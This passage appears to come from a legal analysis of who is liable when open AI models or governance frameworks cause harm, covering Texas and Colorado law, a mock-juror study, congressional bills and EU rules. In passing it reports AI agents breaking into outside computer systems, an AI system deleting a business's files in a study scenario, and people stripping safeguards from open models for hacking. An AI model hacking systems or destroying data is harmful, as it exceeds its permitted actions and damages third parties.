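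Calling the framework voluntary wouldn't settle the question of liability, because the pool standards were voluntary too. A disclaimer would help more against a claim by the clinic than against one by the patient, for the reasons given in the previous section.

If the clinic had tested the tool on the wrong kind of messages, or used it after it failed the 90% test, the patient's claim against the non-profit would be more like the tyre case, because the clinic's departure from the framework would have caused the injury. The framework would then be evidence against the clinic. If the departure had no effect on the injury, such as failing to file a form, Meneely's case suggests that the non-profit couldn't use it as a defence.

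Existing frameworks are mostly less exposed to lawsuits than this imaginary one, because they give organisations instructions to identify and test for risks and seldom include a claim that a particular system is safe. A plaintiff would struggle to show that someone got hurt because an adopter followed an instruction to consider bias. Suing NIST would be harder still, because the federal government has immunity for its policy choices. FINOS looks more like a trade association, since banks help to write its framework for their own industry, but a bank's AI would mostly cause financial losses, which section 324A doesn't cover. The AI Verify Foundation accredits firms, which would bring it closer to the blood bank association if clinics or regulators came to depend on that accreditation.

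Microsoft's toolkit is the most exposed to lawsuits, because it is software that makes decisions. If a warehouse relied on the toolkit and a robot crushed a worker's foot, the worker could cite Microsoft's published warning about robots to prove that it knew of the danger. Microsoft could answer that it had disclosed the limitation, which the pool institute had not done for its standard. Whether that was enough might depend on whether the warehouse's engineers would have seen the warning, and on how easily Microsoft could have shown it during installation.

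A claimant would still have to prove that better guidance would have changed what the adopter did. Snyder could prove this because his blood bank treated the standards as authoritative. Organisations often adopt only the convenient parts of an AI framework, so a clinic might have to admit that its staff would not have read the improved guidance.

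## Texas, Colorado and Congress: laws that divide fault

Courts treat compliance with a standard as one piece of evidence among many, but a legislature can make it a defence. Texas did so in the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Colorado did so in 2024, but later dropped the defence and passed a law that divides damages between the company that made a system and the company that used it.

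The Texas law covers publishers who charge nothing, because it defines a developer as someone whose system is "offered, sold, leased, given, or otherwise provided" in the state. Most of its bans require bad intent. Nobody may build or deploy a system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal effect on a group doesn't by itself prove intent to discriminate. The lender in the first section wrongly refused loans through carelessness, so it probably hasn't broken this law.

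Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the court considers curable and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day. The state keeps the money, and injured people get no new right to sue.

### When someone else breaks the Texas law

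Under the Texas law, a court can't penalise a defendant for another person's prohibited use of the defendant's AI system. Suppose a man in Dallas downloads the games studio's insult generator, retrains it to push a former colleague towards self-harm, and sends her the results. The attorney general could pursue him, but the studio and the original publisher would both have a defence.

The defence doesn't depend on the licence, so a publisher that used the MIT licence has the same defence as one that banned harassment under OpenRAIL. The text also makes no exception for a publisher that knew about the man and did nothing. Read literally, it might even excuse a studio that built the model for this purpose, as long as somebody else used it, though a court would probably hold the studio responsible for its own violation.

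The defence applies only to the attorney general's lawsuit. If the colleague sues the studio for negligence, the Texas law does not help the studio, but she faces the same difficulties as before.

### "Substantially complies"

The other Texas defence protects a company that discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, state agency guidelines or an internal review. The NIST framework matters only for the internal review, which counts if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, calls this defence "self-discovery".

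It is therefore much narrower than a general safe harbour for companies that follow NIST. A company that follows the framework perfectly but first hears of the violation from the attorney general can't use it. The wording is more generous in one respect, because it requires the company to discover the violation but doesn't mention fixing it.

The law doesn't define "substantially". Contract law uses a similar idea for work that is complete in every way that matters. In a 1921 New York case, a builder who had fitted the wrong brand of pipe in a country house could still collect the rest of the price because the pipe was just as good.

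That idea is hard to apply to a framework with no pass mark, which NIST expects organisations to follow to varying degrees. Suppose a lender completes 180 of the profile's suggested actions and skips 20, including all the tests for bias. The lender looks compliant if you count actions, but if the alleged violation is discrimination, it skipped the tests meant to detect that violation. A court should give more weight to which actions the lender skipped than to how many it completed, although nothing in the text requires this.

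Old versions raise a similar problem. The words "most recent version" apply to NIST's generative AI profile, so a lender using a 2023 copy of the main NIST framework could argue that it followed "another" recognised framework, for which the law sets no date. The argument has some basis, since the profile covers generative AI and the lender may be using an ordinary scoring model.

These arguments may rarely matter, because the law punishes intent. The defence would be most useful to a company where, say, one manager secretly set the model to reject applicants of a particular religion and an internal review caught it. An adopter that applied the framework badly probably wouldn't have a review good enough to notice, so it would lose the defence whatever "substantially" means.

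### Colorado drops its framework defence

Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems. It also included a defence similar to the Texas one but stricter. According to IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, a company had to discover and cure the violation, and otherwise comply with the latest NIST framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

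Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that a presidential order in December 2025 criticised state laws like Colorado's, and that a federal lawsuit argued the Colorado act was unconstitutional. The lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement because a replacement was likely. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026.

The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a pending challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, and Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) says the attorney general has to finish writing rules first.

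The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the requirement to run a risk-management programme and the defence for following a framework. Companies that use these tools must tell people about them, explain bad outcomes and offer a human review where that is commercially reasonable. Complying with the bill is not a defence to claims under other laws.

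Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that the new liability rules may still push companies to keep the governance measures that the law no longer requires. This seems right for a lender, since records of its bias tests are worth having if a court is going to decide its share of the blame.

### Relative fault under section 6-1-1707

Section 6-1-1707 applies when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over a decision that such a tool influenced. The court must divide fault between developers and deployers (the companies that use the tool) according to how much each contributed. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract.

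This rule favors publishers of general-purpose models. If the lender turns a free language model into a loan scorer, the original publisher no longer counts as a developer, because an unaffiliated company changed the system's purpose. The lender doesn't count as a developer either, because the law excludes companies that build tools only for their own use. It faces the applicants' claim as the deployer.

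A publisher that releases a free model specifically for scoring loans is more exposed, but it might argue that a free download isn't "commercially available", the term the law uses for much of what developers do. Texas avoided this doubt by using the word "given". If the law does cover the publisher, it has to document the model's known limitations and notify every deployer directly about important updates, which is hard if it doesn't know who downloaded the model.

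The publisher's documentation also helps determine whether the publisher is liable. A publisher could tell users to test for bias before each use, then argue that a lender who skipped the test was using the model in an undocumented way. The applicants could reply that scoring loans was the documented use, and that skipping the test only increases the lender's share of the fault. The applicants' reading fits a law about relative fault better, because the other would let publishers avoid liability by adding instructions to their documentation.

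In Colorado, an acceptable-use policy helps determine whether the law applies at all, even to people who have never seen the policy. Normally, a policy matters only between its publisher and someone who accepted it. The Colorado law doesn't cover a tool that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language if a policy forbids using its output for these decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. The lender couldn't easily rely on the policy, though, because configuring the chatbot to judge loans would bring it back under the law.

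Colorado also voids contract terms that make a lender cover a developer's liability for the developer's own part in the discrimination, or vice versa. The exception is a use the developer never intended or documented, if the developer met its disclosure duties. Meta could therefore probably enforce the Llama indemnity against a lender, because it doesn't market Llama for scoring loans. If it did, the indemnity would be void for Meta's own share of the fault.

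### When the party at 70% can't pay

Suppose a publisher markets a free model for scoring loans and conceals tests showing that it is biased. A lender uses the model without testing it. Applicants it refused win $1 million, and the court puts 30% of the fault on the publisher and 70% on the lender.

| Situation | Publisher pays | Lender pays | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both can pay | $300,000 | $700,000 | $1 million |
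| Lender is bankrupt, and each owes only its own share | $300,000 | Nothing | $300,000 |
| Lender is bankrupt, and liability is joint and several | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full amount from any defendant at fault, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Colorado's new law allows it only as far as existing law does. The state's general rule in injury cases limits each defendant to its own share unless the defendants deliberately acted together, so the applicants would probably receive $300,000.

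Some courts spread a bankrupt defendant's share among the others in proportion to their fault. In one case where the bankrupt party was 50% at fault, the other shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. If the publisher is the only other defendant, it takes on the bankrupt party's whole share, as it would under joint and several liability.

The case for relative fault is that a publisher shouldn't pay for a lender's mistakes. Under pure joint and several liability, a volunteer who was 1% to blame could owe the whole $1 million. Some states compromise by making a defendant pay the other defendants' shares only if its own share reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. Under that rule, a publisher 30% at fault would owe only its own share, and the applicants would still lose the $700,000.

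The rule has a worse effect if the percentages are reversed. Suppose the publisher is a student with no money who bears 70% of the fault, and the lender is a large, solvent company. The lender pays $300,000 and the applicants lose the rest. The lender is better off using the student's free model than if it had built the same faulty model itself. Relative fault therefore gives adopters some reason to prefer software from publishers without money, unless courts treat that choice as part of the adopter's fault.

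### How mock jurors reassign blame from the AI

Dividing fault by percentage also works only if people can do it sensibly. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 199 Americans recruited online as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: criminals faked a kidnapping with a cloned voice, a man with kidney problems followed an AI diet plan, an author's manuscript leaked, and an AI system deleted a business's files.

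In the experiment, the jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the person using it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide fault again among the other three. Finally, the jurors learned how their percentages would turn into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

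At the first stage, 36% of the jurors who passed an attention check blamed the AI system in at least one of their cases. What they did with that blame afterwards varied a lot. Three jurors gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript and then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, after removing the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
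| Another | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| The third | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first juror moved all of the AI's blame to the company that deployed it. The second raised everyone's share in proportion. The third moved blame to the victim and the user, and reduced the company's share. In a state that deducts the victim's share from the damages, the third juror's change would reduce the damages for a $1 million injury by $150,000.

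Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". It occurred in 71 of 97 answers (73%) if the deploying company ought to absorb all of the AI's blame, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if scaling up everyone's share in proportion is acceptable. The lower figure is better evidence of a problem, because the higher one counts jurors who kept everyone's relative blame the same. Even the lower figure may include jurors who simply changed their minds, since no comparison group answered twice without the instruction about the AI.

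The researchers also examined whether jurors would change their findings to get a victim more money. After learning about rules with a sharp threshold, jurors crossed it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who hadn't learned the rule. One juror cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% when 50% would have meant no compensation. None of the jurors who explained such changes mentioned the money.

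Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could safely apply joint and several liability to people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, as Nevada and Oregon do for some toxic spills. This would help the applicants in the $1 million example but, as the researchers acknowledge, not a victim whom jurors blame directly. The evidence that jurors won't abuse such a rule is fairly weak, because many answers were far from a threshold to begin with. Online volunteers who never discuss the case together may also differ from real juries.

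The study also has a gap for open models because it treats the developer and the deploying company as one party, on the ground that two corporations can settle their shares by contract. A lender that downloads a free model hasn't negotiated a contract with the developer. How jurors would split blame between a publisher and an adopter, the question Colorado's law raises, remains untested.

### Bills in Congress

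Congress hasn't passed a general AI liability law, and bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. The proposals would divide responsibility in different ways.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, goes furthest in treating AI as a product. It would let injured people sue a developer in federal court over an unreasonable design, inadequate warnings or a dangerous defect. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. That rule could well cover the clinic that retrained a free model into a triage tool. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability, so the usual disclaimer in an open licence could be challenged.

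Hawley introduced a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A licence can't protect anyone from prosecution, and the owner of a hacked system hasn't agreed to it. An indemnity could still move the civil damages from developer to operator unless the law forbade it, as Colorado's does. Blaming the developer is much harder to justify when someone else strips the safeguards from a downloaded open model and uses it for hacking than when the developer runs the agent itself.

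A week later Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. According to Wu (2026) in Semafor's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* also describes it as a way for injured people to win damages. The focus on third parties is a good one, since ordinary negligence law often leaves them without a claim, and a publisher's disclaimer wouldn't normally affect them.

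Other proposals rely on a duty of care. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes a draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would require both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In September 2026 a group of senators was negotiating a duty limited to catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the proposal would also have overridden state AI laws, which could have put the Texas and Colorado laws at risk. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month.

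The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, is mainly about preventing harm before a model's release, so a patient or loan applicant would still need state law to claim compensation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced its outline on 19 November 2026 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) group it with two other bills that would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

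Critics say the SAFE draft would cover versions of a model that others fine-tune later. Whether they are right depends on how the draft defines a model and its developer, which the sponsors can still change. If the original publisher were responsible for every fine-tuned copy, it would have to answer for changes it can't see or stop, and might not release the weights. But exempting fine-tuned copies would let a company avoid the rules by slightly retraining a model that the regulator had blocked. Colorado's test, which depends on whether someone has changed what the system is for, would handle the loan scorer sensibly but would work badly for a model whose safeguards someone has removed, because the model's stated purpose might not change.

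### Shields for developers

Some proposals would protect developers instead. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 was the first stand-alone bill to offer AI developers a liability shield in return for openness about training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). It is aimed at tools for doctors, lawyers and other professionals, who would remain responsible for relying on them.

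The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has proposed tiered liability shields that would vary a developer's protection with the level of risk. This makes more sense than a single shield for all developers. A student who posts a model for sorting recipes could have nearly complete protection, while a company that publishes a model for sorting urgent medical messages would have to qualify for protection through testing and disclosure.

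Tiers are harder to apply to open models, because the publisher has to choose a tier before anyone knows what adopters will do. The same general-purpose model might sort recipes in a kitchen and triage chest pain in a clinic. If the tier depends on the publisher's intended use, publishers have a reason to describe their models as harmless. If it depends on actual use, the student could lose protection because of a clinic's decision.

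A shield that depends on disclosure would remove the incentive Nobel and colleagues identified to keep safety tests private, and a clinic could read the results before relying on the model. But if the clinic ignored the results and then went bankrupt, an injured patient could not collect from either the clinic or the developer. A legislature that grants the shield could require adopters in high-risk work to carry insurance.

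## European Union law: the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, lets regulators fine companies that break its rules, but it gives injured people no right to compensation. The Product Liability Directive gives them that right, and EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Both laws make allowances for free software, but on different terms, so a company that publishes an open model can benefit from the AI Act's open-source provisions and still have to compensate an injured person.

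### What the AI Act exempts

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A system is a working product, such as a chatbot, that usually contains a model. The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems. The main exception is high-risk systems, which include tools for scoring loan applicants and triaging emergency patients. The exemption also doesn't cover practices that the Act bans outright, or the rules on telling people that they are dealing with AI. The lender's loan scorer and probably the clinic's triage tool would therefore be subject to the Act even under an open-source licence.

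The AI Act's rules for models cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider is normally the organisation that developed it and released it under its own name, even for free. An open-source licence removes some of the provider's duties, unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

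| Provider's duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
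| Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | Doesn't apply | Required |

The copyright duties remain because publishing a model's weights reveals little about its training data. To be exempt from informing other companies, a publisher must make public the model's weights, its architecture and information about its use, including its capabilities and limitations. A company that posts weights with an empty model card would not qualify.

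An adopter that modifies a model rarely takes over these duties. Under the guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third as many calculations as the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, the threshold is 10²⁴ calculations. The clinic that retrained a model on old patient messages would have used a tiny fraction of this, so the original publisher would still be responsible for the model, but the clinic could be the provider of the triage system.

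The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on a model can file a complaint against the model's provider.

### Which licences count as open source

The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, though they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Under the guidelines, a model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, bans redistribution, or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The Llama 4 licence has such a user threshold, so Meta can't claim the exemption for Llama 4, though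 it could for the Apache-licensed Muse Glimmer.

The model must also be free of charge. A publisher loses the exemption if users have to buy support to make the model work, or if they can only reach it through a website with paid advertising. A company that gives away the weights and charges for optional services, such as cloud hosting, can still qualify.

Two passages in the European Commission's guidelines are hard to reconcile on whether a licence may forbid harmful uses. One paragraph requires a licence to allow use without any restrictions, apart from requirements to credit the author and share the model on similar terms. A few paragraphs later, the Commission accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Those terms must be proportionate to the risk and rest on objective criteria that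 don't unfairly target particular users.

The more specific paragraph presumably prevails, so an OpenRAIL licence could qualify even though the Open Source Initiative would reject it. Bans on exploiting children or discriminating against protected groups easily fit the Commission's description. BigScience's ban on medical advice is more doubtful because it covers harmless as well as dangerous advice. The guidelines don't explain whether one excessive restriction disqualifies the whole licence, so a publisher that wants both the exemption and some restrictions would be safer with a short list of serious harms than with BigScience's thirteen items.

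### Model cards that assign responsibility to users

Few publishers mention the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) reports a search of more than 4.2 million Hugging Face repository cards, the public pages that describe a model, dataset or demonstration app. Two people read every card that seemed to mention the Act and discarded the false matches, many of which came from other uses of "AIA", such as the code for the Arosi language.

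That left 1,394 cards, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 described models, and 955 of those made a statement about compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or short paragraph. Some publishers declared that they complied, while others passed responsibility to users. One card, for example, required Europeans to accept that EU law, including the AI Act, governs what they do with the model. The study doesn't report how many cards did this. It also misses publishers who follow the Act without naming it, so it is better evidence of what publishers write than of whether they comply.

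A publisher can't relieve itself of its own duties by stating in a model card that users are responsible for them. Suppose a start-up in Munich releases a general-purpose model without publishing a summary of the training content, and writes on the model card that users are responsible for complying with the AI Act. The Act requires the provider to publish the summary, and the start-up is the provider because it developed and released the model. Its users couldn't write the summary because they don't know what the model was trained on. The Commission could fine the start-up even if every user had accepted the statement. At most, the start-up could ask its users to reimburse it under a contract, if it could prove that there was one.

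The sentence is accurate about the user's own duties. A clinic that builds a high-risk triage system has obligations under the Act, and a reminder of them in the model card may help the publisher show that it acted responsibly.

A publisher's statement excluding the EU market can shift a duty under the AI Act to a developer. If a developer outside the EU builds a non-EU publisher's model into a product and sells the product in Europe, the European Commission normally treats the publisher as the model's provider. But if the publisher has clearly excluded the EU market, including products meant for it, the developer becomes the provider and must supply a summary of the training data, even though it may never have seen that data.

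Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's multimodal models in the EU probably isn't complete enough to have this effect, because Europeans may still use products that others have built on those models.

Some publishers on Hugging Face misunderstood the Act. One claimed to be outside its general-purpose rules because its model took fewer than 10²³ calculations to train, a threshold that appears in the Commission's guidelines but not in the Act. Others may assume that posting a model on the site makes it open source. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models there declared a machine-readable licence. A model with no licence at all can't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption.

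Users don't do much to correct these mistakes. The study found 15 discussions in which someone alleged a violation, and one user started ten of them. In three of those ten, other people reported that user as a spammer.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive replaces one from 1985. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), it covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date that a recent correction moved forward by a day. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so a model uploaded in 2025 will probably stay under the old rules, which left it open to dispute whether software was a product.

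The new Product Liability Directive settles that software is a product, whether people install it, reach it through the cloud or get it inside a device. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The directive doesn't mention model weights, but the argument for excluding them looks weak. A publisher could argue that a file of numbers is information, which the directive excludes, because it does nothing until a program runs it. But the directive covers software because running it can cause damage, and it treats any intangible item built into a product as a component.

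The directive excludes information, which protects most publishers of governance frameworks. A bank customer could not use the directive against FINOS over a flawed paragraph in its framework. But Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is software, and courts have to consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. If the toolkit failed to stop a warehouse robot from crushing a worker's foot, the worker could claim against Microsoft without proving carelessness.

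Liability under the Product Liability Directive is strict, but the injured person still has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, considering its intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable use, including some misuse. This makes misapplication harder to use as a defence than in negligence. A publisher that states in its model card that the model gives medical diagnoses on request would struggle to argue that medical use was unforeseeable. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a publisher can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable fault. A warning may still matter if the use was very unusual.

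Proving that a neural network is defective is difficult, so the directive eases the claimant's burden of proof. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer then has to disprove it. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules designed to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems seem to qualify, but the EU has postponed them to 2027 and 2028, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note, so early claimants can't rely on them.

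Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including psychological harm that a doctor has recognised
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and anything used only for work
- loss or corruption of data that the person doesn't use for work

The new rules also remove a €500 deduction from property claims, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* by the Austrian blogger and software developer Januschewsky (2026).

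The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. That excludes the refused loan applicants and people who lose money by letting AI agents handle it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. The directive wouldn't make the agent's seller compensate them.

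### Free software and commercial activity

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting code on a public repository isn't commercial in itself, and a non-profit supplying free software usually isn't acting commercially either. A volunteer, a university laboratory or the AI Verify Foundation therefore normally wouldn't be liable under the directive. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

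Free downloads from companies are harder to classify. Alibaba doesn't charge for Qwen and needn't collect personal data from people who download it. It could argue that the directive mentions only payment and personal data as signs that free software is commercial. But the directive's definition of commercial supply includes supply "free of charge", with products handed out in a sponsoring campaign as an example. A company that releases a model to attract customers for its cloud service does something similar. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, doesn't expect the exclusion to cover a free tool on a company's website, but isn't certain. Courts will have to settle the question, and the liability of most large publishers of open models depends on the answer.

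An OpenRAIL licence forbids some uses, so it doesn't fit the Product Liability Directive's description of free software as something that anyone may run, copy and change. The Commission's allowance for safety terms doesn't help, because its guidelines apply only to the AI Act. This is a smaller problem for volunteers, who have another defence in never having put the model on the market in the course of business.

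### Adopters who change a model or build it into a product

A company that builds free software into a product it sells is liable for defects in that software. If the software came from a volunteer, only the company is liable under the directive. If it came from another business, the injured person can claim the full amount from either business.

An adopter also becomes a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product and then selling it or putting it into service. For products without a more specific test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, performance or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates or increases a hazard. A clinic that retrains a general model for triage probably meets both conditions. It can escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part it hadn't changed, but that is hard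 when retraining may have adjusted values throughout the model.

Under the AI Act, the clinic isn't the model's provider because it used too little computing power, but under the directive it can be the tool's manufacturer because that depends on the change in purpose and risk. The directive's test suits misapplication better, since an adjustment that takes little computing power can make a model much more dangerous.

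The adopter takes over the manufacturer's liability only if it modified the product outside the original manufacturer's control. The directive defines control to include authorising a modification, and an Apache licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this could leave the publisher liable for changes it never saw, and might excuse the clinic that made them. Courts will probably look for something more specific than a general permission. The directive's introduction states that a manufacturer doesn't consent to others' additions merely by making them technically possible or failing to forbid them. But that passage concerns adding components, not modifying the product, and an Apache licence expressly permits modification.

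### Contracting out

No contract term can limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so the disclaimers in the MIT, Apache, OpenRAIL and Llama licences have no effect on a claim under the directive. National laws can't cap the liability either.

The ban protects only the injured person. Businesses can still agree who finally bears the cost, subject to national law. A product maker may agree to waive its right to recover money from a small software company, and an open-source licence's liability clause might amount to such a waiver. If Meta had compensated a patient, it could still try to recover the money from an adopter under the Llama indemnity.

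Under the directive, another party's carelessness doesn't reduce what the patient receives. A manufacturer that was partly responsible for a physical injury would owe the whole amount and bear the risk that the others couldn't contribute, whereas under Colorado's rule applicants can lose a bankrupt lender's share of their damages. The directive's rule is hard on a small company whose model someone else used badly, but the company, unlike the patient, had a choice about whether to put the model on the market.

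### How far EU countries have got

A directive sets rules that each country must put into its own legislation. Reed Smith counted the countries' progress less than four months before the deadline:

| Stage in late summer 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law published | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
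| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished its law, which parliament passed on 8 October and the government published on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry took comments on its draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament.

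If a country is late in putting a directive into national law, people injured there generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and injured people may be able to claim damages from the state, but neither is as good as a direct claim against the company. For example, someone hurt by faulty software in Vienna in January 2027 could have a weaker claim than someone hurt by the same software in Munich.

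EU countries can't make their rules stricter or looser than the Product Liability Directive except where it allows them to. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but countries may exclude this defence, and Finland will continue to do so. This could matter a lot for AI models, because their developers often can't predict how they will fail.

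### One heart attack, three releases

Suppose a model that sorts patients' messages by urgency is released under the Apache licence in January 2027, and it underrates the urgency of heart symptoms in women. A woman in Cologne writes to her clinic about chest pain, the model marks her message as routine, and she has a heart attack two days later. Her losses come to €400,000.

In the first version, a volunteer posts the model and the clinic runs it unchanged. The volunteer is outside the directive. The clinic isn't a manufacturer either, at least on Januschewsky's view that a business doesn't become a manufacturer by using AI internally. So the woman has to prove that somebody was careless. Her best claim is against the clinic, which let software rank chest pain without a nurse checking, and she will be fully compensated if the clinic has insurance. She could also sue the volunteer under the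 German Civil Code, but would have to show that the volunteer did something wrong.

In the second version, a company releases the same file, also for free, to attract customers to its paid hosting service. If a court accepts that this is a commercial activity, she can claim the €400,000 from the company without proving carelessness. Neither the Apache disclaimer nor the clinic's failure to use a nurse affects her claim. She still has to prove that the model was defective, but it was unsafe at the task it was meant for.

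In the third version, a software firm builds the model into an app and sells it to the clinic. The firm is liable for the whole app, including the model. If the model came from the company in the second version, she can claim the full sum from either business.

| How the model reached the clinic | Who is liable without proof of fault | If the software firm is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's free download | Nobody | No firm involved |
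| Company's free download | Company | No firm involved |
| Volunteer's model in the firm's paid app | Firm | Nobody is |
| Company's model in the firm's paid app | Firm and company, each for €400,000 | Company pays it all |

The directive allows countries to set up compensation funds for people injured by a bankrupt manufacturer's product, but doesn't require them to. Without a fund, the injured person would have only the fault-based claims in the third row of the table. Even so, it makes sense to hold the firm liable, because it chose the volunteer's model, could test it and charged for the result.

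If the company in the second version is American or Chinese, the woman may also have trouble collecting. The directive lets her claim instead from the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. But the AI Act excuses publishers of open-source general-purpose models from appointing a representative, so those models may not have one. It is also unclear who imports a file that the clinic downloaded itself. She might claim against the hosting website as a distributor, since distributors become liable if they can't identify a responsible business in the EU within a month. But it is unclear whether a site like Hugging Face counts as a distributor.

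### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, alongside the new product rules, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The proposal covered more than physical injury, so the refused loan applicants could have used it to get the lender's test records if national law gave them a claim. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

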